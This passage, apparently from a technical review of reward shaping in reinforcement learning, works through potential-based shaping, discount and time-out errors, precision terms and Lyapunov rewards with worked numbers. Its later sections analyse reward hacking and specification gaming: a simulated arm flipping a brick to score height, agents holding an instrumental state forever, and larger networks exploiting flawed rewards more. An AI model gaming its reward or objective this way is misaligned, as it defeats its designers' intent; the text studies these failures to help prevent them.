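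Researchers disagree about what potential the last state should have at a time-out. Grześ requires it to be 0 at any cut-off, as do Müller and Kudenko, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar compute it as usual. The right choice depends on whether the learner bootstraps. Let V be the true expected return from a state. Under exact shaping, a learner with accurate estimates holds V − Φ instead. If it bootstraps at the time-out, the last step is worth

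r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = r + γV(s_T) − Φ(s)

and the final potential cancels. Setting Φ(s_T) to 0 in the shaping reward would make this too low by γΦ(s_T). For a pendulum with Φ = E and 20 joules when time runs out, the error is 19.8 at γ = 0.99.

If the time limit is part of the task, the learner should not bootstrap at the limit, because nothing after it counts. In one experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that could observe the remaining time learned to jump forward just before the end to increase its distance. The potential at the limit has to be 0, because keeping Φ(s_T) would overvalue the last step by γΦ(s_T).

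Long episodes make the issue less serious. With γ = 0.99 and the 324-step limit that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, γ³²⁴ is about 0.04, so the remainder, discounted to the start of the episode, is at most 4% of the largest potential.

A potential of 0 at time-outs can also mislead a learner that can't observe elapsed time. In one experiment, Müller and Kudenko used a 25 × 25 grid with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95. They lowered the potential by 20 to offset the step penalty for a Q-table starting at 0, so any ending gave a reward of roughly +20, whether at the goal or at a time-out. Some agents then kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. In runs with this kind of offset, agents either learned the route to the goal very quickly or failed to learn it within 250,000 steps.

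### A missing discount factor

Jeon and colleagues left γ out of their humanoid's shaping term deliberately, but it is also easy to do by accident, because Φ(s′) − Φ(s) looks like a natural measure of progress. The difference from the exact form is

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is exact shaping. The rest is an ordinary reward for being in a state with high potential, worth 1 per step when γ = 0.99 and Φ = 100. An agent that stays at Φ = 100 receives a shaping reward of 0 at each step, whereas exact shaping would give it −1. Over an unlimited future, the discounted sum of these missing penalties is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent keeps the whole potential as extra return.

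In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and the position number as potential, leaving the discount out of the shaping term does not change the optimal behaviour. Walking straight to the goal returns 1.9, while the best alternative, walking to position 2 and then shuttling between 2 and 1, returns 1.47. If the designer doubles the potential, the straight walk returns 2.18 and the shuttling returns 2.95, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. If the shaping term included the discount, no multiple of the potential would have this effect. A rough check is therefore to compare (1 − γ)Φ with the task reward per step.

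A wrong discount has a similar effect. The γ in the shaping term must be the one the learner uses, as Devlin and Kudenko note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). If a designer raises the learner's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 but leaves the shaping term's at 0.99, each step into a state with Φ = 100 carries an unintended penalty of 0.9.

Rewards written by language models can have the same flaw. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that its generated rewards do not enforce the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once may change the best path, because a detour through the milestone can yield a higher return than the direct route.

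### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to fade out an energy hint as the agent improves, or to refine Φ from new data. Devlin and Kudenko proved that a changing potential is safe if the shaping reward is

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent reached s, and t′ the time at which it reached s′. Each potential keeps the value it had on arrival, so the agent gives up on departure exactly what it gained, and the sum still reduces to −Φ(s₀, t₀).

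The shaping terms no longer cancel if the code evaluates both potentials with the newest potential function. Suppose Φ = wE, the pendulum's energy E is 20 joules, and w drops from 1 to 0.9 between two steps. Ignoring the discount, the agent gains 20 in shaping reward on entering the state and loses 18 on leaving it, for a net gain of 2. A scheduled energy coefficient, as in Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping, has the guarantee only if it multiplies a potential and the code reuses the value computed on arrival. The guarantee doesn't cover a changing weight on a direct cost such as squared torque, because each weight defines a different goal.

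Devlin and Kudenko tested their result with potentials that never settled. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, one agent received a random potential between 0 and 50 for every state it entered. Another received a random potential between 0 and its distance from the goal, which tends to reward moving away. They ran 1,000 attempts per experiment and repeated it 100 times. Both agents learned the 41-step route, although more slowly than an agent without shaping. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values does not extend to such potentials, because Q-values set at the start can't reflect later changes in Φ.

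*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the time-indexed result to keep improving a potential throughout training, using a model that interprets images and text. But the proof follows a single path in time order, and many algorithms learn from transitions out of order. Soft actor-critic and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), for example, store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them.

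Suppose a state has potential 3 early in training and 0 later, with γ = 0.9. A stored early step into that state still has a shaping reward of +2.7, while a later step out of it subtracts nothing. The learner combines the two when it estimates the value of passing through the state, so it can overvalue that route by 2.7 even though each shaping reward was correct when the agent received it.

One repair is to store only the task reward and calculate the shaping each time the learner draws a transition, using the current Φ for both states. This avoids the error in the pendulum example because the learner also recalculates the shaping for the earlier step into the state. All samples in an update then share one potential, to which the ordinary theorem applies. The value estimates still have to adjust whenever Φ changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*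 (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation among the features of deep reinforcement learning that affect whether the guarantees hold. Normalisation usually divides rewards by a running estimate of their scale. A fixed divisor is harmless, but a changing one acts like a changing coefficient. If the divisor rises from 1 to 2 between entering and leaving a state with potential 3, the agent gains 2.7 and loses only 1.35. In practice the divisor usually changes slowly, so the uncancelled reward from any one step is small.

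### Potentials that depend on the action

Some advice is about actions, such as telling the pendulum's motor to push in the direction of motion. In 2003 Wiewiora and two colleagues extended potentials to cover such advice, with a shaping reward of

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. From any state onwards, the sum now reduces to −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action that the agent is choosing. The shaped Q-values are therefore too low by Φ(s, a), and the agent has to add this back before it compares actions. Suppose the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the designer gives the right action a potential of 3 and the wrong one 0. The shaped values are −2 and 0, so an agent without the correction picks the wrong action.

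Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to spare designers the work of finding a potential. The designer supplies any bonus, such as 1 for each step right or down in their grid. While learning its main Q-values, the agent also learns Φ, as the expected discounted sum of the bonus with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled,

Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γ × (expected value of Φ(s′, a′))

Rearranging this shows that the shaping reward the agent receives, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the designer's bonus on average. The paper claimed that the method also preserves the optimal policy. It argued that if Φ starts at 0 everywhere, nothing needs to be added back when choosing actions, so the agent can pick the action with the highest Q-value.

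These two properties can't both hold for every bonus. An agent that receives the bonus on average, with no correction, has the same incentives as one that receives it directly. In the corridor, a direct bonus for forward steps made it optimal never to reach the goal.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, identified the error in the proof. The amount to add back is the value of Φ at the time of the choice. The proof used its starting value, which is correct only for the first state and action that the agent visits. On a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a bonus of 1 for certain moves away from it, the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. This failure had not appeared in the earlier experiments because they used only helpful advice.

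Adding back the current Φ fixed the problem, but the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even when the advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues explain that a positive bonus keeps pushing Φ further below 0. The correction then subtracts more from an advised action than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, then chooses the action with the highest value of

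Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ is negative for advised actions, subtracting it makes them more attractive. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a fixed number of attempts, after which the agent is an ordinary learner. In the small grid, this method found the best route despite bad advice. With good advice, it sped up learning in the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task. However, the fading period was tuned to the advice, with 5 attempts for bad advice and 50 for good in the small grid. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune the fading period that way.

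The algebra shows that the objection is correct. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which proposes its own newer method, also accepts the objection.

### Exact shaping with imperfect learning

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a finite training run may not find one. Müller and Kudenko gave agents in the 25 × 25 grid what should be the best possible potential, the true value of each state. An agent whose Q-table started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose tables started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. A second experiment used a potential based on distance to the goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. For each of three starting Q-values, only one of the constant shifts they tried on the potential produced the best route within 250,000 steps, although none of these shifts changes the optimal policy.

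Their tests with DQN included Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out, much like the pendulum with a weak motor. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and they used the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the shifts they tried. The better one added 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, which cancelled the penalty.

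The same kind of shift badly hurt performance in a pole-balancing task. With γ = 0.99, adding b to each ordinary step also adds b/(1 − γ), or 100b, to the step that ends the episode. The agent therefore gains the same discounted total, 100b, whether it lets the pole fall at once or balances it forever, so the optimal policy stays the same. But when b was positive, the trained agents scored close to zero, probably because they had learned to let the pole fall to collect the large final reward.

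Algorithms that adjust the policy directly have related problems. The shortest-path potential in the experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar gives an agent 0.01 for each step it spends at its starting distance from the goal. Before discounting, an agent that stays at that distance until the 324-step limit collects 3.24, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects only about 0.1 from this part of the reward. The full discounted sum removes nearly all of this advantage, but PPO learns from rewards over shorter stretches. The agents also have a limited view of the grid. The guarantee does not require them to see all of it, because the cancellation holds along every path, but Φ depends on a map position that the critic can't observe, which makes V − Φ harder to learn.

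Even a potential with no useful information can change what agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko trained two agents on a game with a reward of 10 if they coordinate, −10 if they fail to, and 5 if the first agent chooses a safe option. With several agents, the guarantee is that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Both the safe option and successful coordination are equilibria. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in fewer than 10% of cases. With random potentials, they coordinated more often because the shaping changed how they explored and therefore which equilibrium they reached.

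## Precision and stability terms

An effort penalty can pull a machine away from a target that takes force to hold, because a nearby position may take less force. How far it pulls depends on the weight and shape of the precision term, which rewards the machine for being close to the target.

### Four shapes

Let e be the distance from the target. The usual precision terms are squared error (−e²), absolute error (−|e|), a bell-shaped function of width σ such as exp(−e²/σ²), and a fixed bonus whenever the error is within a tolerance. They differ most in how much reward the agent gains by reducing the error a little more. The table gives that gain per unit of error removed, for σ = 0.1 and a bonus of 1 within a tolerance of 0.05.

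| Error | Squared | Absolute | Bell-shaped | Tolerance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | about 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A squared-error penalty gives a strong incentive to move closer when far from the target and almost none when near it, while an absolute-error penalty gives the same incentive at every distance. A bell-shaped reward gives the strongest incentive at a middle distance and almost none very far from the target or very close to it. A tolerance bonus gives an incentive only at the edge of the tolerance band, where the reward jumps from 0 to 1.

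Adding a constant to any of these terms can also matter. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) offers absolute and squared errors in two versions, one always negative and one shifted so that perfect tracking scores 1, because some agents learn differently from positive and negative rewards. The shift does not change the optimal policy if every episode has the same length. If the agent can end an episode early, negative rewards encourage it to do so, while positive rewards encourage it to continue.

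### An arm that sags

Suppose an arm must hold a load at 45° from hanging straight down, and let e be its sag below that position in radians. Gravity has less leverage on a lower arm, so for small sags the holding torque is about τ₀(1 − e), where τ₀ is the torque needed at the target. With weight w on squared error and λ on squared torque, each step costs

we² + λτ₀²(1 − e)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best error:

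e = λτ₀²/(w + λτ₀²)

With w = 1 and λτ₀² = 0.01, the best error is about 0.01 radians, or 0.57°. No finite w brings it to zero. At the target, the squared error has zero slope, while the effort penalty falls by 2λτ₀² per radian of sag, so a small enough sag always reduces the effort penalty more than it increases the error penalty. Reducing the sag to a tenth of its size takes about ten times the weight.

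If w|e| replaces we², sag adds a penalty of w per radian and reduces the torque penalty by at most 2λτ₀² per radian, so the best error is exactly zero once w is at least 2λτ₀². Here that threshold is 0.02, and w = 1 is fifty times larger. Just below the threshold, at w = 0.019, the best error is 0.05 radians.

Near the target, a bell-shaped reward of width 0.1 and height 1 behaves like squared error with a weight of 100, so the best sag shrinks to about 0.0001 radians. But if the arm starts half a radian too low, the bell is practically flat, so only the effort penalty varies. The agent can then increase its immediate reward by letting the arm drop further, although holding the target would give a much higher reward. With a tolerance of 0.05 radians and a bonus of 1, the optimal policy lets the arm sag to the edge of the tolerance, 2.9° too low, because that position takes the least effort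 within the tolerance. This is fine if the designer considers every position within the tolerance equally good.

A designer who knows the load can remove the conflict by penalising the difference between the torque and τ₀. That penalty is λτ₀²e², which is zero at the target, so both terms have their optimum there whatever their weights.

### An offset that comes from learning

A trained controller can miss its target even when the optimal policy does not. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a simulated car to keep a set gap behind another car driving at constant speed. Holding the gap takes no acceleration, so effort and precision don't conflict as they do for the arm. A numerical optimiser confirmed this, leaving a final gap error below a thousandth of a millimetre with both squared and absolute costs.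 Controllers trained with DDPG (an algorithm for continuous actions) ended 27 cm off with squared costs and 0.29 cm off with absolute costs.

The small penalty may explain this. With the paper's scaling, a 27 cm error adds about 0.0001 to the squared cost at each step, or 0.065 over all 600 steps, out of a total of about 9.2. An agent therefore gains little by removing the error. Under the absolute cost, the same error would add 3.6 over the run, out of a total of about 20.

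A drawback of the absolute version was large spikes in jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. The spikes may not have come from the precision term, because Wang and colleagues had switched all three terms of the cost to absolute values, including the one on jerk. An absolute penalty is the same for one jerk of size 2 as for two of size 1, whereas a squared penalty is twice as large for the single jerk of size 2.

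To fix this, they kept the squared costs and added a penalty on error accumulated late in the run, which reduced the final error to between 0.7 and 0.9 cm without large spikes. But the accumulated error isn't one of the three variables the agent observes, so the reward no longer depends only on the observed state and the action. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) instead adds accumulated-error feedback to the controller's output, and also reports a large reduction in error. Such feedback helps a learner that stops short of the optimum, but it would not straighten the sagging arm if the reward stayed the same, because the sag is optimal under that reward.

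### Lyapunov functions as potentials and as rewards

Distance alone can be a poor guide for a moving machine, since a pendulum that passes through upright at high speed is about to leave it. Control theory offers a better measure called a control Lyapunov function, V. This is a generalised distance that at least one available action can lower from every state except the target. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that any policy that lowers V at every step will stabilise the machine at the target, so long-term stability can be tested by checking whether each step lowers V.

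A designer can use V as a potential by setting Φ = −V. The shaping reward is then V(now) − γV(next), and the optimal policy stays the same. Using −V directly as a reward at each step adds the goal of reaching the target quickly. For example, if V starts at 1 and γ = 0.99, the shaping reward adds 1 to the return of both a policy that lowers V by 10% per step and one that lowers it by 5%. The per-step reward −V adds −9.2 to the first policy's return and −16.8 to the second's.

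Westenbroek and colleagues chose a form between the two, adding V(next) − V(now) to the cost. Because V(next) is not multiplied by the discount factor γ, an ordinary cost of (1 − γ)V(next) remains, and V has more influence on the optimal policy when γ is lower. V does not change the optimal policies at γ = 1, but at γ = 0 the agent considers only the next step and relies on V to account for everything later.

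The change of optimum is deliberate here. Problems with a low discount factor are easier to learn, but under ordinary costs their optimal policies may fail to stabilise the machine. The paper proves that if some action can always lower V by at least the ordinary cost of that step, the optimal policy stabilises the machine at every discount factor. On a real four-legged robot, with γ = 0, training on five minutes of data considerably improved an existing controller's speed tracking. In simulation, with each method using its best discount factor, this method took about 2,000 steps to reach a tracking error that a squared-error cost took about 24,000 steps to reach.

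These benefits depend on a V that suits the machine. The researchers tested a pendulum with a V designed for unlimited torque, which favours swinging straight up. A weak motor can't lower that V at every step of the swing-up. The agent still learned to stabilise the pendulum, but it needed a discount factor high enough for later rewards to outweigh the temporary rise in V.

*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* proves that when V is used as a per-step reward, including in the bell-shaped form exp(−V/σ²), an optimal policy brings the machine to the target at an exponential rate from nearby states. The bell's flat outer part limits the range of states the proof covers. With γ = 0.99, no effort penalty and a required fall in V of 10% per step, the theorem's condition can hold only where V is below about 2.4σ².

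The proof for this form also assumes that the machine can rest at the target with zero input and that the effort of some stabilising controller shrinks at least in proportion to V. The sagging arm meets neither condition because it needs torque τ₀ at the target, where V is zero. It would meet both if the input were measured relative to τ₀.

In a test with a simple mass pushed along a line, a policy trained with PPO stayed within the theoretical bound from 2,000 different starting states. The theorem does not cover the paper's walking humanoid, whose target is a repeating gait rather than a single state, so the evidence for walking robots is experimental. In *CLF-RL*, Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025) tested such rewards on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and reported better performance than with a classic tracking reward.

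### Rewarding sensitivity or calm

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast small differences in a system's state grow or shrink, not how far the system is from a target. The textbook definition averages this rate over infinite time, which usually gives one value for the whole system. A local exponent averages it over a short period starting from a given state, so its value depends on that state and can be used as a reward.

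Nguyen and colleagues calculate local exponents by following one small displacement for each dimension of the state. At every step they record the logarithm of each displacement's growth, then make the displacements perpendicular again, because they would otherwise all line up with the fastest-growing direction. They divide each displacement's total by the elapsed time to get the exponents. Their reward, SuPLE, is the sum of the positive exponents, so it is highest where the machine is most sensitive.

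A pendulum is most sensitive in the upright position, so a reward for sensitivity leads the agent there without the designer having to specify it. Ridges of high sensitivity also extend far from the top, which gives the agent something to follow during the swing-up. SuPLE, the sum of positive Lyapunov exponents, succeeded on the double pendulum from the hanging start, where even the largest Lyapunov exponent alone failed. There is no theory yet of how far such ridges extend in other machines.

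According to the paper, SuPLE can't express an arbitrary goal. With this reward, the arm that should hold its load at 45° would have an incentive to swing past that angle to the top.

In a July 2026 study of the Kapitza pendulum, Andrejev used the opposite sign and rewarded low exponents. The pendulum's rod has no motor. Its pivot shakes up and down, and fast enough shaking makes the upright position stable. The agent chose the pivot's vertical acceleration for a 30 cm rod and was heavily penalised for moving the pivot more than about 10 cm from its centre. Without that penalty, it could have earned a low exponent by accelerating the pivot downwards forever, faster than gravity, with the rod trailing above it.

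The trained agent started with the pendulum 10° from vertical and falling. It stopped the fall at 15° and then reduced the swing to ±0.01°. The pendulum settled about 0.25° from vertical, not in the "strictly upright" position described in the abstract.

The reward does not directly penalize a lean, and Andrejev's approximate theory suggests why a small lean might help. When the rod is exactly upright, vertical movement of the pivot can't turn it, so the agent cannot damp a disturbance and the exponent can't fall below zero. The lean may therefore be part of the optimal behaviour, as the arm's sag is. But the theory does not predict 0.25°, and Andrejev leaves open whether that angle gives the lowest exponent. He describes the behaviour of one trained agent, so incomplete learning could also explain the lean.

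A high reward also doesn't prove stability. The equation for the tiny displacement treats the pivot's motion as fixed in advance and includes no friction, so displacements cannot shrink in every direction at once. The reward tracks a displacement in only one starting direction for a quarter of a second, so it can be high while a displacement in another direction grows. The recorded swing of ±0.01° is better evidence that the controller works.

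For comparison, Andrejev trained an agent with the same algorithm on a squared-angle reward scaled by 25. It kept the pendulum up, but with chaotic motion around vertical and a much larger amplitude. Researchers who had earlier used a squared-angle reward with DDPG failed to keep the pendulum up and suspected the reward. Andrejev's result makes it unlikely that the reward was the only cause.

The chaotic motion is probably related to how little the squared term changes near upright, where a 1° lean is penalised by only 0.0076 per step. The exponent does not shrink in this way, because a tiny displacement from upright grows at the same rate however small the lean. Andrejev reports only one weight for the squared angle, chosen to give rewards of similar size, so a larger weight or an absolute-angle term might have done better.

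### Rewards from verified safety models

A safety proof can also supply a reward term. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, such as a train that moves smoothly but switches between accelerating and braking. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch start from such a model and a proof that it obeys speed limits. They derive a monitor, a formula that checks whether an action fits the model, and then turn its yes-or-no result into a margin that is positive when the action is safe and negative when it is not. If several conditions must all hold, the overall margin is the smallest of their individual margins.

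Their basic reward adds the margin only when it is negative, because rewarding a large safe margin could make the agent too cautious to make progress. The margins can also mix speeds, distances and accelerations, so the two researchers rescale them with functions that keep the sign. One option is a bell-shaped curve centred on a preferred distance from the limit. Another cubes the negative margins to punish violations more severely. Cubing turns a violation of 2 into 8, but it also turns 0.5 into 0.125, which weakens the penalty for small violations. For speeding by less than one unit, they use a cube root instead, which turns 0.5 into about 0.79.

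A third version uses the margin as a potential, with γ = 1 in the shaping term. This preserves the optimal policy exactly only if the learner also uses γ = 1.

They tested these rewards on a simulated car that had to drive fast on a road with successive limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. With the basic reward, some agents broke the limit where it was about to drop. In a deliberately unusual setting that favoured meeting each limit by the end of its zone, the agent trained with the rescaled reward reached 80 km/h at the end of the 80 km/h zone and entered the 40 km/h zone too fast. Agents trained with the basic and potential-based rewards did not violate the monitor in that setting.

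The basic reward also converged in 1,250 training epochs, compared with 3,000 for the original hand-written reward, but the two used different learning rates. The proof applies to controllers that always satisfy the monitor. Once the monitor becomes a reward term, the agent can trade a violation against speed or energy, and the proof no longer covers the agent's behaviour.

### Measuring the wrong point

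All these terms assume that the measured quantity represents what the designer wants. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The agent learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm, alongside the reward of 1 for the complete stack. They also added smooth distance terms, bounded so that the agent could never earn more by approaching the next stage than by completing it.

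Several earlier versions of the reward failed. In one, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking it would have meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

In another case, the agent flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it on the blue one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward measured the height of the red brick's bottom face, which the agent could raise by turning the brick upside down without picking it up. Using a different function of that height would not have helped, because the flipped brick scored well on the height itself. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick.

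## How much harm a small added reward can do

A guidance term added directly to the reward, and not as a potential, may still do little damage if it is small enough. A standard result supports this, but whether the term counts as small depends on what the designer compares it with.

### A limit on the loss

Suppose two rewards, A and B, differ by at most ε at every step. Any one policy then has two returns, which differ by at most

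ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives this as part of a more general result that also covers errors in the model of the machine's motion.

Now let the designer care about A while the agent finds the optimal policy for B. Switching from A to B lowers the return of A's best policy by at most ε/(1 − γ). Under B, the agent's policy does at least as well as that one. Switching back to A lowers the agent's return by at most another ε/(1 − γ). Measured by A, the agent therefore falls short of the best policy by at most

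2ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 2, and the loss can be that large. Suppose the agent chooses once between two rooms and stays there forever. Reward A gives 0.02 per step in the first room and nothing in the second, while reward B gives 0.01 per step in both. An agent trained on B is indifferent between the rooms, and if it picks the second, it loses 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 under A.

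Whether 2 is a small loss depends on the task. If A can be 1 at every step, the best return is 100 and the agent loses at most 2% of it. If A is 1 only once, when the agent reaches a goal, the best return is at most 1, so the agent could lose all of it and still be within the limit of 2.

The limit also weakens as the horizon grows, because the same error can recur over more steps before discounting makes them negligible. It rises from 0.2 at γ = 0.9 to 20 at γ = 0.999. A goal reward that the agent can collect only once does not grow in this way, so a long horizon favours repeating the error over reaching the goal.

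For a bonus that is never negative, the limit halves to ε/(1 − γ), because adding the bonus can't lower the return of A's best policy. In the earlier corridor, where γ = 0.9 and reaching the goal is worth 1.62, this guarantees that the agent still reaches the goal if the forward bonus is below 0.162. The optimal policy changes only at about 0.54, so the guaranteed threshold can be well below the real one.

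### A state worth passing through

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a modest bonus produces the worst possible behaviour. The example has three abstract states, which are easier to picture as those of a robot arm on a production line.

The arm waits for a part, which arrives with probability p at each step. The reward is 0 per step for waiting, −1 per step for holding a part, and M for delivering it, after which the arm goes back to waiting. In the waiting and holding states, the arm can either move on or stay in the same state. The paper calls delivery the terminal goal and holding the instrumental goal, a means to that end. It ranks policies by their average reward per step over unlimited time, without discounting.

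With M = 20 and p = 1/50, an arm that delivers every part waits 50 steps on average, holds the part for one step and delivers it in the next. It earns 19 every 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step. An arm that picks up a part and never lets go earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

Suppose a designer wants to encourage picking up parts and raises the reward for holding from −1 to 1. Delivering every part now earns 21 every 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, while holding one part forever earns 1 per step. The optimal policy never delivers anything, and its true reward is −1 per step. The optimal policy changes when the reward for holding passes 20/51, or about 0.39. Just below that value, it is still exactly what the designer wanted.

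Holding forever becomes optimal when its reward exceeds pM/(1 + p). The reward of M/20 that Marklund and colleagues use is therefore large enough only if p is below 1/19. Their diagram of the possible policies uses p = 1/15, and at that value M/20 would leave the intended behaviour optimal.

### Conflating reward with value

A designer could arrive at such a bonus by rewarding states for what they lead to. The value of a state, V, is the total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average when the agent starts there and acts optimally. Holding a part incurs a penalty, but its value is almost as high as that of delivery because delivery is one step away.

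Marklund and colleagues say that a reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with value if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

The number β, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. With M = 20 and p = 1/50, and with the value of waiting set to 0, a degree of 0.1 gives these rewards:

| State | True reward | Value | Reward with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
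| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding | −1 | 18.27 | 0.93 |
| Delivering | 20 | 19.63 | 19.96 |

The reward for delivery has hardly changed, but the reward for holding is well above the threshold of 0.39. A degree of about 0.07 would be enough to make the arm hold on forever.

The paper's main theorem is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to an average of −1 once M is large enough and p small enough. The proof assumes p < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 0.1, that means p < 1/30 and M > 900, although the table shows the same failure can occur with M = 20.

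Geometry explains this sensitivity. Each policy spends some share of its time in each state, and its average reward is the sum of those shares weighted by the states' rewards. The possible shares form a triangle whose corners correspond to three policies: always waiting, always holding and delivering every part. A weighted sum reaches its maximum at a corner, so as the rewards change, the optimum jumps from one corner to another. When p is small, no policy can deliver often and the triangle is nearly flat, so a slight change in the direction of the reward vector can move the optimum.

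### Small compared with what?

This example is consistent with the earlier limit. The designer added 2 to the reward for holding and nothing elsewhere. Since the bonus is never negative, the average loss can be at most 2 per step, and the actual loss is 1.37. With discounting at γ = 0.99 and starting from the waiting state, delivering every part is worth 35.8 and holding one forever is worth −66.4. The loss is therefore about 102, which is below the limit of 200.

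The bonus of 2 is a tenth of the 20 for a delivery, but more than five times the 0.37 per step that the intended behaviour earns. In the theorem, the bonus also grows with M. With M = 1,000, p = 1/50 and β = 0.1, the reward for holding rises from −1 to about 95. "Slight" therefore describes the share β, whereas the 2ε/(1 − γ) limit depends on the absolute size of the change. If the agent can collect a bonus at every step, the designer should compare it with the intended behaviour's average reward per step rather than with the reward for reaching the goal. The effort weight at which standing still becomes optimal depends on a similar comparison, between a cost at every step and a distant payoff.

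The same guidance does no harm when it is given as a potential. Suppose Φ is 0 for waiting, 18 for holding and 20 for delivering, close to the values in the table. Without discounting, the arm gains 18 for picking up a part, gains 2 for delivering it and loses 20 for returning to waiting, so the shaping adds nothing over a full cycle. An arm that keeps holding the part gains 18 once and then 0 at every step. That single gain has no effect on the average over unlimited time, so the two policies still earn 0.37 and −1 per step.

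Bahrpeyma cautions against saying that a cycle generates no shaping reward when rewards are discounted, because individual steps can still give a positive shaping reward. The cancellation applies to the discounted total over the whole future, as with the pendulum's energy potential.

True values are the ideal potential, as Ng and colleagues recommended, but they can be a bad reward. If the designer uses V itself as the added reward (β = 1), holding forever is optimal at p = 1/50 whenever M is above about 1.02. Marklund and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 result by Knox and others on rewarding an action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. Rewarding the advantage preserves the optimal policies because it has the potential-based form. Apart from a constant in the average-reward case, the advantage equals the true reward plus the expected change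 in value. But Knox and others found that agents did badly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### How far the example generalises

According to the paper, two properties make an environment sensitive to conflation. The agent cannot visit high-reward states often, and it can easily make frequent visits to some high-value states whose reward is well below the average.

The first property explains why the pendulum's direct energy bonus was much more dangerous when the agent received a single reward for reaching the top, which ended the episode, than when it received a reward of 1 for every step near upright.

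The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work, along with the question of how the failure shows up in real environments. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Their best evidence from a trained agent comes from earlier work by Ibarz and others on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward was learned from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The conference version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), cites a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs. That fits their explanation, but it was not a controlled test. The evidence from a second game, *Private Eye*, is less clear, because the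 agent apparently also received learned reward for almost catching a suspect.

A learned reward can conflate reward r with value V because people judge a short clip partly by what it leads to. Suppose a person compares two single moves from the same state and tends to prefer the one that ends in the more valuable state. A common learning method assumes that such choices depend only on the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons linking all the states, this method learns V instead of r. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a remedy that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and learns both the reward and value functions from the choices.

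### More capable agents

An agent can exploit a flawed reward only if it finds the behaviour that the flaw favours. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them on the true one. As network size increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them.

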